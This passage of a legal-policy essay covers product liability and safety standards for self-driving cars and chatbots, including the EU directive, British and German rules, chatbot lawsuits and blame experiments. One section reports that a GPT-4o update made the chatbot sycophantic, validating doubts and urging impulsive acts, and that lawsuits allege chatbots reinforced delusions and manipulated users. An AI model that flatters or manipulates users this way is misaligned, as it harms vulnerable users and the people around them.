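A fleet with the wider margin passes the test but still causes three injuries per 100 million miles, and those three people may have no claim over its design. *The Regulatory Function of the New Product Liability Directive* (Rimkutė, 2026) describes how strict liability can make a safer design cheaper than repeatedly paying damages. In the fleet example, a company that paid for every injury would choose the wider margin because it would save $150,000 overall. A company that paid only for defective designs would have a similar reason to choose it, but its customers and the public would bear the $600,000 cost of the remaining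 injuries.

### What Europeans are entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. If the company sold the pedestrian's car before then, the old rules would apply.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that missed the deadline, the pedestrian's lawyer would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

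The directive explicitly counts software as a product, so a developer that sells driving software to a car maker can be liable along with the car maker. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. Compensation also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter to chatbot users as well as crash victims.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), decided under the 1985 rules, the judge said that the safety people are entitled to expect can be higher or lower than the safety they actually expect. More than a hundred patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test that could detect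 it. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, even though the risk was unavoidable at the time. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a risk was avoidable.

A survey could show how safe people expect self-driving cars to be, but a judge would decide how much safety they are entitled to expect. If most people expected the cars never to hit anyone, the judge could set a lower standard. The judge could also set a higher one if most people expected the cars to tailgate because human drivers do. Judges have good reason to expect more of a machine that never gets tired than of the average driver.

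A German court rejected a similar argument about low expectations in June 2026, though not in a product liability case. Google had argued that people generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly, but the court still held it liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). A court may likewise decide that users' low expectations of a chatbot don't lower the standard its developer must meet.

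A company with safer competitors is better protected under the directive than under section 2(b). Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one is on the market, although a court would probably still hear evidence about the better one when deciding what people were entitled to expect.

It also helps people who cannot explain how a machine failed. If the pedestrian presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its survey, training data and test results. The court presumes that the car was defective in any of these situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

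- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Proving a defect would be excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The brake failure probably counts as an obvious malfunction, but the steering does not, because the car steered as its designers intended. For the steering, she would have to rely on the other presumptions or prove the defect directly.

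The company has several possible exemptions, but the survey supports none of them. One protects a maker if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. If a law prohibited cars from distinguishing between people by age, and obeying it caused the injury, the company might escape liability. Following public opinion doesn't qualify, because public opinion is not a legal requirement. Obeying a minimum standard isn't enough either, because a rule that cars must keep at least one metre from cyclists does not stop a company from keeping two.

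Another exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. A company that surveyed thousands of people about brake failure can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Companies also generally can't escape liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software updates under their control.

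### An update that users liked

OpenAI followed human approval too closely in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were geared too much towards pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

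During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies using several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to quit a job in anger. A frank reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 5 from the main signal and 9 from users. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.4 to 5.8. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.0 to 6.5. The user ratings are the same in both cases, but the flattering reply scores higher once the developer gives them more than about 43% of the weight.

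Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this "the wrong call". It began restoring an earlier version on 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

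Users' ratings differ from average moral choices because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply to their own message. A man who suspects his family of plotting against him may like being told he is right, but might answer differently if a survey asked how to treat someone else with the same suspicion. A chatbot fitted to people's judgments about other people's problems might therefore flatter less. But a developer that relies on approval still has to decide whose approval to measure and how much it should count. OpenAI accepted this when it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", though it was discussing how it releases models, not admitting legal liability.

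Someone injured because of the update would have a strong case under the risk-utility test. The earlier version of GPT-4o was an existing alternative design, and OpenAI showed that it could restore that version quickly. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the flattery caused the injury and that the earlier version would have prevented it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also discouraged sycophancy, so the company could hardly argue that users should have expected sycophancy.

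### Chatbot lawsuits

The first major American ruling on these questions, *Garcia v Character Technologies*, concerned another company's chatbot. A Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the Character.AI app manipulated users with disturbingly realistic characters that posed as real people, and even as lovers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside strict product liability.

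On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her conclusion that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". At this early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. Scenarica's *The Warning Label* reports that the case then settled, in a package covering four states, before any appeals court could review her ruling. Goldman's sceptical commentary, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

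Conway's distinction is hard to apply to flattery. A sentence that tells a user his family is plotting against him expresses an idea, but rewarding the model for replies that users like is a design choice that makes such sentences more likely. Plaintiffs will want to focus on the training, and developers on the words. A developer that says its chatbot merely reproduces what people approve of would draw attention to the training, because it would have to explain how it measured approval and used it to shape the chatbot's behaviour.

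OpenAI faces many more suits. In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed. His parents object to OpenAI's original design of GPT-4o. OpenAI has denied causing his death and argued that he misused ChatGPT. Under the usual tests, misuse is a weaker defence if the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

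In February 2026, a judge in the Superior Court of California combined the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint management (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs who requested this alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed. They blamed features including its humanlike mannerisms, its memory for intimate details and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". The judge decided only that the cases belonged together, and paused them until a trial judge could take over.

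One of the 12 suits concerns Zane Shamblin, a young man who died by suicide. His parents claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users instead of refusing or ending the conversation, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. Their complaint thus suggests an alternative design. A court using the risk-utility test would also have to consider that design's disadvantages, because a person in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot suddenly stops responding. Courts can estimate injuries per 100 million miles for cars, but estimating how many people a more cautious chatbot would help or harm would be much harder.

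Another suit is closer to the pedestrian's situation because it involves the death of someone who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Her estate is suing in state court, while his has a separate federal case that includes a design defect claim. In April 2026, a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because the state proceedings might not resolve every issue. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

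If the estates' allegations are true, Soelberg's approval of the replies would be a poor guide to their safety. His mother had no chance to rate them. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings gives no weight to other people those users might hurt, just as a survey of car buyers would leave out pedestrians.

OpenAI's other defences don't depend on typical conduct either. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

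States have brought a different kind of claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. These suits rely on consumer protection laws, so a state might win by proving that the company misled people, without proving a design defect. Evidence that most users liked the chatbot would do little to rebut that charge.

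### Bills that would make chatbots products

Some legislators want to settle by statute what Conway decided for one app. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and two weeks later a committee approved it and sent it to another committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* by EPIC, a privacy organisation. EPIC helped write the model bill that supporters say A5607 is based on.

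The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Other proposals go beyond product law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties calling for civil and criminal liability for people who misuse advanced models and for the companies that make those models.

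If a chatbot were classed as a product, plaintiffs would not have to answer the argument Character Technologies made about tangible goods, but under ordinary product law they would still have to show a defect. A developer could tell the jury that most users preferred the warmer, more agreeable version, and the jury could count their enjoyment as a benefit of the design. The jury would have to weigh that benefit against the harm to users and bystanders for whom the chatbot's agreement was dangerous.

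## What have lawmakers required of self-driving cars?

Judges and juries decide after a crash whether a car was safe enough, but a government that authorises self-driving cars has to decide beforehand. Lawmakers have therefore had to choose which human drivers a car must match. Some have also made rules about how a car may choose between victims.

### Why Britain rejected the average driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. When judging safety, the Secretary of State must have particular regard to a published statement of principles. The Act requires these principles to be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer with them than without them.

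The Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, the Commissions put forward three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
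- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions concluded that this was a political question and left it to ministers, who chose the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The government says this standard is higher than the average because average driving includes the driving of people who are tired, distracted or drunk. An example with invented figures shows how much difference they can make. Suppose careful drivers cover 95 million miles and cause 2 injuries per million, while impaired and distracted drivers cover 5 million miles and cause 20 per million. The average is

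(95 × 2 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 2.9 injuries per million miles.

A fleet that matched this average would injure 45% more people than careful drivers do over the same distance. It would also fail the Act's other aim of making roads safer, because replacing human drivers with it would leave the danger unchanged.

A developer could copy the majority of drivers instead of the average. Most driving in this example is careful, so software that copied only the most common behaviour would not imitate drunk drivers. But it would still speed on any road where most drivers speed.

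Under the last of the ten draft principles, if a company uses data from human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. A company could still model its cars' behavior on human conduct, but it would first have to exclude bad drivers from the data. This resembles Tobia's reading of Holmes, in which the law's standard is the usual conduct of prudent people.

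### Objections to the standard

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports an earlier consultation on the same standard. Of 66 relevant responses, 56% supported the standard, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. None of the opponents thought it too strict. Some respondents wanted to eliminate deaths and serious injuries, and others doubted that cars no better than a careful driver would reduce collisions. One argued that the standard was "materially lower" than the one civil law applies to consumer products. The government replied that it was setting a minimum and that product safety law would still have a role.

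When the government asked again in 2025, several respondents called the standard unambitious for machines with such good sensors. Research by DG Cities, cited by the Department for Transport, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. But companies said nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it, and the government feared that requiring more than international rules do would delay the cars' arrival.

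Delay is a serious objection, because a car that is only slightly safer than the drivers it replaces still prevents injuries. The complaint about definitions is weaker, because the government concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either.

The government also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average. They often found the phrase ambiguous, and tended to describe careful driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash statistics. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

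The draft principles also describe behaviour, such as predicting hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The British government decided against a numerical safety target, partly because the cars would have to drive so far to prove that they met it. Suppose careful drivers seriously injure someone once every 20 million miles on average. A fleet that was exactly as safe would still have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 60 million miles without seriously injuring anyone. A new fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a serious injury before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than careful drivers.

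Waymo has published results for a similar distance in the United States, 56.7 million miles, over which its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The Department accepts this as evidence that one company's cars are safer than the average driver, but it does not expect British fleets to produce enough data soon.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government had announced no decision by early December. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement would come before it in 2027. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

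### The UN and EU benchmarks

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules too require vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, though only "as a general concept". The resulting regulation will take effect six months after the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object.

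Manufacturers may get considerable freedom in deciding what a competent and careful driver would do. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the rules, would have each manufacturer explain how it made that decision. The manufacturer could model such a driver, list the behaviours expected of one, or combine methods, and no method would count as better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard while expecting different behaviour from the driver. A manufacturer that used data on real drivers would have to select those drivers appropriately.

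The European Union already has a benchmark closer to the average driver for some fully automated vehicles, such as those that run on fixed routes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It didn't specify that the human driver in that comparison must be a careful one. A car that drove like the average human might pass, though "comparable services" could mean that a driverless bus has to match professional bus drivers.

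The United States is further behind. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the federal road safety agency is collecting comments until July 2027 on what its voluntary guidance should cover.

### Who answers for the driving

The driver of an ordinary car is responsible for how it is driven. When the British government authorises a self-driving car, it must record a company as the "authorised self-driving entity", which could be the developer or the car maker. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (Department for Transport, 2024) describe this company as responsible for the way the car drives. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to keep the car safe.

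Some cars will still need a person who can take over. While such a car drives itself, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and grants immunity from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives. If the car runs a red light or kills someone, the user-in-charge has committed no driving offence. The immunity has limits:

- It ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.
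- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a car that the person has parked illegally and left.
- A person loses it by tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

The user-in-charge must also stay awake, fit to drive, and off the phone. They must make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy and that any children are wearing seatbelts. A robotaxi may have no user-in-charge, in which case a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems.

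This immunity covers crimes, not compensation. The law firm commentary *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, from Shoosmiths, explains that insurers compensate victims of accidents involving automated vehicles under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. In Britain, the injured pedestrian could therefore claim from the car's insurer without proving that the developer had done anything wrong. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, which might offer its survey as a defence against the insurer's claim rather than the pedestrian's.

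### Rules about whom a car may hit

Germany has gone further than Britain in regulating the choice between victims. Its 2017 ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission said that governments should license self-driving cars only if they do less harm than human drivers, and that a car should damage property or hit an animal to prevent injury to a person. It also proposed a ban on distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident.

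The commission's reasoning also counts against the typical-conduct defence, because it suggests that a driver's excuse would not carry over to a company that programmed the same choice. The commission said that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. A court can make that judgment afterwards, knowing the circumstances, but the commission doubted that anyone could turn it into a general instruction and program it in advance.

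Germany added requirements for self-driving vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under section 1e, a self-driving vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle would endanger human lives whichever way it goes, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

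Some of the preferences in the Moral Machine data fit this law, but others contradict it:

| Preference in the survey | German statute, when lives are at stake |
|---|---|
| People over animals | Required |
| More lives over fewer | Not expressly settled |
| The young over the old | Prohibited |
| Women over men | Prohibited |
| Athletes over overweight people | Prohibited |
| Executives over the homeless | Prohibited |

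A car built to follow all these preferences could therefore break German law by doing what most respondents wanted. As with Pan Am's passengers, showing that many people share the preference would be no defence. The company would have to remove these traits from the system's calculations, however clearly the public favoured using them. Comenius Blog's *Top priority* reports that the EU's 2022 regulation similarly prohibits discrimination by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable.

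Whether a car may favor the larger group is a harder question, because the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. The commission opposed offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. The statute requires the system to reduce harm but does not specify whether it may sacrifice one person to save three.

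The statute also doesn't mention passengers or pedestrians, which are roles in traffic and not obviously personal characteristics. The commission was stricter and said that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't, but the statute left this rule out. The rule would count against a company whose cars hit pedestrians to spare passengers, though the company might argue that someone crossing a road is taking part in traffic.

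A car can still be careful near children if it is banned from choosing victims by age. Britain's draft principles include consideration towards pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people, so a car may slow down because it sees a child or a pensioner ahead. Slowing down reduces the danger to everyone, whereas favouring the child in a crash moves the danger to the pensioner.

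A developer that trained its cars on recordings of human drivers could find it difficult to prove compliance. A company that uses a survey can see that its respondents favoured the young. Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to steering, and might learn the same preference without anyone noticing. Japan told a UN working group in October 2026 that the decisions of such systems are hard to inspect and the causes of their accidents hard to trace, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Japan's paper.

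### A safe fleet and a wrongful crash

A car also makes moral choices when nothing has gone wrong. When it passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving away from the lorry protects its passenger but brings it closer to the cyclist. Over millions of miles, small differences like this determine who gets hurt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new fleet replaces human drivers over the same distance:

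| People injured in a year | Human drivers | New fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In cars | 70 | 20 |
| On foot or bicycles | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The fleet injures 40% fewer people overall, so it would pass a test based on the average. But it makes passengers safer by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk, so it would probably violate Britain's sixth draft principle, under which self-driving cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

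Even a fleet that is safer for every group can cause a wrongful crash. Of the 60 people this fleet injured, perhaps 50 stepped or swerved into its path too late for any car to stop, and the other 10 were hurt because the software misread a traffic light. The fleet prevented 40 injuries overall, but those 10 people can fairly say that a careful driver would have stopped. Conversely, a fleet with a poor record can have a crash that no driver could have prevented.

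The UK Parliament requires the Secretary of State to monitor the general performance of self-driving cars and report on it every year. The government must also investigate individual incidents that might justify a penalty. An authorised car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence had a person been in control. Careless driving is one such offence, and British law defines it as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

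After a single infraction, the Secretary of State can fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, require it to compensate people who suffered loss, or suspend the car's authorisation. The Secretary might be lenient if the company has a good safety record, but the infraction still stands. Under Diamantis's combined-rate test, a low enough injury rate would clear the same company of negligence in all 60 cases.

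When the Act compares a car with an imaginary human driver to decide whether the car has committed an infraction, it also assumes that nobody can prove anything about the driver's mental state. On its face, this means a company could not excuse its car's swerve by saying that a person would have panicked.

In the injured pedestrian's case, an investigator would ask whether a careful and competent driver whose brakes had failed would also have stayed on course. The company's survey doesn't show this, because it measured which outcome people preferred. Driving standards don't help much either, since they mostly describe how to avoid such a situation. If the investigator decided that a careful driver might have hit her too, the steering would probably not count as an infraction. The Secretary of State could still penalise the company if it had breached a condition of its authorisation, such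 as a requirement to check the brakes for faults.

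## Do people blame developers less when a machine chooses as most people would?

Jurors, customers and voters decide for themselves who is to blame for a crash, whatever a statute requires of the car. The typical-conduct defence can persuade them only if they would forgive an ordinary person for making the same choice and would judge a machine by the same standard. Psychologists have tested many times whether people judge machines and humans by the same standard, and some have also asked people what they think of the company that built the machine.

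### Four versions of one accident

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a story about a mine train with no brakes or steering. The train is heading for a wall, and the crash will kill all four miners on board. Someone at a switch can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead.

Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stands at the switch. In the second, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" does. The third adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. The fourth also has the programmed robot, but its questions are whether it is permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

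| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the 5.6-point gap on the second question could easily be chance. This supports the defence's third premise, that the same act deserves the same judgment. But approval of the robot fell by about ten points when the story mentioned its engineers, although the robot did the same thing. Approval of the engineers was about as low.

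The comparison between the engineers and the repairman matters most to a developer, whose defence is that people should judge the company as they would judge an ordinary person. The evidence for a difference between the two is borderline. The engineers scored 8.2 points lower than the repairman on permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 points lower on what should happen (p = 0.058). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The gap between the engineers and the robot on what should happen is much clearer, at 13.4 points (p = 0.001).

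With about 250 people per version, an experiment would miss a real difference of eight percentage points roughly half the time, so borderline results are unsurprising even if the effect is real. Pooling the versions makes a difference easier to detect. In the pooled data, about 71% of participants accepted the sacrifice when the story left out the engineers, and about 62% did when it mentioned them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in a thousand. This comparison deserves some caution because it is easy to find a favorable grouping after seeing the results.

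Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why the engineers make a difference. The first is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. The second is that people object to handing such a decision to a machine at all. The researchers also used a language model to sort participants' brief explanations of their answers. Reasoning based on duties and rules, rather than outcomes, rose from 17.3% of answers about the robot to 26.7% of answers about the engineers. The objection that robots shouldn't make life-and-death decisions appeared in 12.4% of answers about the programmed robot but only 5.6% of answers about the engineers, even though the engineers were the ones delegating the decision. These results seem to favour the first reason, though the sorting was exploratory and the answers were short.

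Either objection would be hard for the car company to address, because a car needs some policy for a brake failure and the company has to delegate the steering to software. Showing that most people would have made the same choice does not answer someone who thinks nobody should have written the choice down in advance.

### What should the survey have asked?

Chen and Xie point out that a developer that wants to follow public opinion could match people's views on any of three things: how a person should act, how a machine should act in the same situation, or how a designer should program the machine to act. Participants in the Moral Machine judged what a car should do, which is the second. Recordings of drivers are closest to the first, although they show what people do, not what anyone thinks they should do. Only the third concerns what the company did, which was to program the machine.

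In the train story, a company that used majority rule would build the same robot whether it followed people's views on what a person should do or on what engineers should program, because 65.3% of participants still wanted the engineers to program the sacrifice. The choice between these targets matters more when opinion is close to even. Suppose 55% of people think a driver should stay on course, but support is eight points lower when they consider how engineers should program a car. A company whose cars stay on course could truthfully say that most people would want a driver to do the same, but the pedestrian's lawyer could point out that only 47% wanted the cars programmed that way. With a gap of eight points, this happens whenever support for the driver's choice is between 50% and 58%.

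A system that matches the full distribution of opinions would not meet the third target even when the majority is large. It would divert about 73 trains out of 100 if it were fitted to what people want from the repairman, and about 65 if it were fitted to what they want from the engineers.

The eight-point gap comes from one story about a train, and it might be smaller or even reversed for cars. The engineers in the story could program the robot to do nothing and let the train continue. A car's software is in control whether the car swerves or stays on course, so the company has to program one or the other. But people who dislike programmed sacrifices may see staying on course as the closest thing to leaving events alone. If so, drawing attention to the engineers could increase support for staying on course, the choice that injured the pedestrian.

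The company could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking respondents how it should program its cars, but those who approved of its choice might still blame it after a crash. Chen and Xie measured approval, not blame. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said it should be diverted. Someone who holds both views might blame the engineers whichever choice they programmed.

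The story also didn't specify whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie suggest that people may judge an explicit rule more strictly because it looks more deliberate. Software trained on a survey falls between the two, since no engineer wrote the rule but the company collected the answers to produce one.

### Blaming the machine

Malle and colleagues first used the mine-train story in 2015 and have since studied blame as well as approval. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies that confirmed their earlier finding that people blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing.

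According to Chen and Xie, thirteen studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025 found that people hold humans and robots to similar standards in such dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. One explanation is that people sympathise with a human who has to make a terrible choice, but not with a robot.

People can therefore hold a human and a machine to the same standard but afterwards excuse only the human. This weakens the third premise, because the defence needs equal blame, not just equal standards. It also suggests that the company's car made the choice for which a machine is more likely to be blamed, since staying on course resembles doing nothing. The comparison isn't exact, though. A robot that does nothing in the train story lets four people die to spare one, and participants may blame it for the greater number of deaths, whereas the car would have injured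 one person either way.

Other experiments disagree about whether machines get more blame than people:

- **Trolley dilemmas:** PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which participants blamed an AI more than a human for acting in the trolley problem, which is much like the mine-train story. In the footbridge version, where saving several people means using another person's body to stop the trolley, they blamed the two equally.
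- **Driving mistakes:** In the first study in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read six stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. They blamed machine drivers more than human drivers. They blamed both less when the situation was complex, so a machine can get some credit for facing a hard problem.
- **Broken norms:** Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants. Blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine.

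The last result is the most useful to the company. If people blame machines only for breaking norms, they have little reason to blame a car that they think did the right thing. But they could still blame the company for breaking a norm, for example by selling a car whose brakes failed.

People may hold humans and machines to similar standards only in dilemmas like the runaway train. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) studied what they call value forks, where people want a machine to follow different values from a human in the same situation. Chen and Xie describe the study as finding that people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit when sharing scarce resources. Kneer and Viehoff expected no such difference in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where most people favour saving the larger number. A hospital that trained software on what people want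 doctors to do with scarce ventilators might therefore fail to match what the same people want from the software. The defence's third premise would then be false, regardless of how people judged the developer.

### When a person shares the controls

Many cars divide the driving between a person and a computer, which gives people someone else to blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* reports five experiments on these cars by Awad, Levine and colleagues, some of whom helped create the Moral Machine. American participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. One driver had been steering, and a second had been monitoring the first and could have intervened. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in most of the experiments they also rated how far each had caused the death. In some versions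 they rated the company that designed the car instead of the car itself.

When only one driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the human more:

| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1: drivers in four combinations | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 |
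| 3: choice between killing one and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

People judged the machine less harshly when a human was also involved. In the second experiment, a machine that drove alone and failed to swerve around a pedestrian scored 75.6. The score fell to 59.5 when a human supervised the machine and to 48.5 when the machine supervised a human.

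Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers when a driver has also made a mistake, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. In the largest and most representative sample, the difference was under three points out of 100, which seems too small to decide many verdicts. In *Benavides*, the jury put about two-thirds of the fault on the driver but still made Tesla pay.

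The third experiment is the closest to the injured pedestrian's case because it involved a true dilemma. Swerving from one pedestrian into five raised a driver's score by about 12 points. In the first two experiments, where the driver could avoid killing anyone, making the wrong choice raised it by about 64 and 58 points. People seem to care much less about how a driver resolves a dilemma than about an avoidable mistake. A developer may therefore attract little blame for the choice it copied from the public, but this also means that copying the public can't remove much blame. The company has more to fear from evidence that it could have prevented the brake failure.

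Other research on shared control has produced mixed results on who gets blamed. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that he had become less able to avoid the crash, including when his mind had simply wandered. But the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a study of semi-autonomous cars in which participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. Differences between the crash scenarios may explain the disagreement. It would be risky for a developer to assume that a human driver will take the blame.

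### When nobody else is driving

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, by McManus and Rutchick, examined how people judge the owner of a self-driving car after a fatal crash. The car's features affected how responsible the owner seemed. One feature the study varied was whether the owner or the manufacturer had programmed the car.

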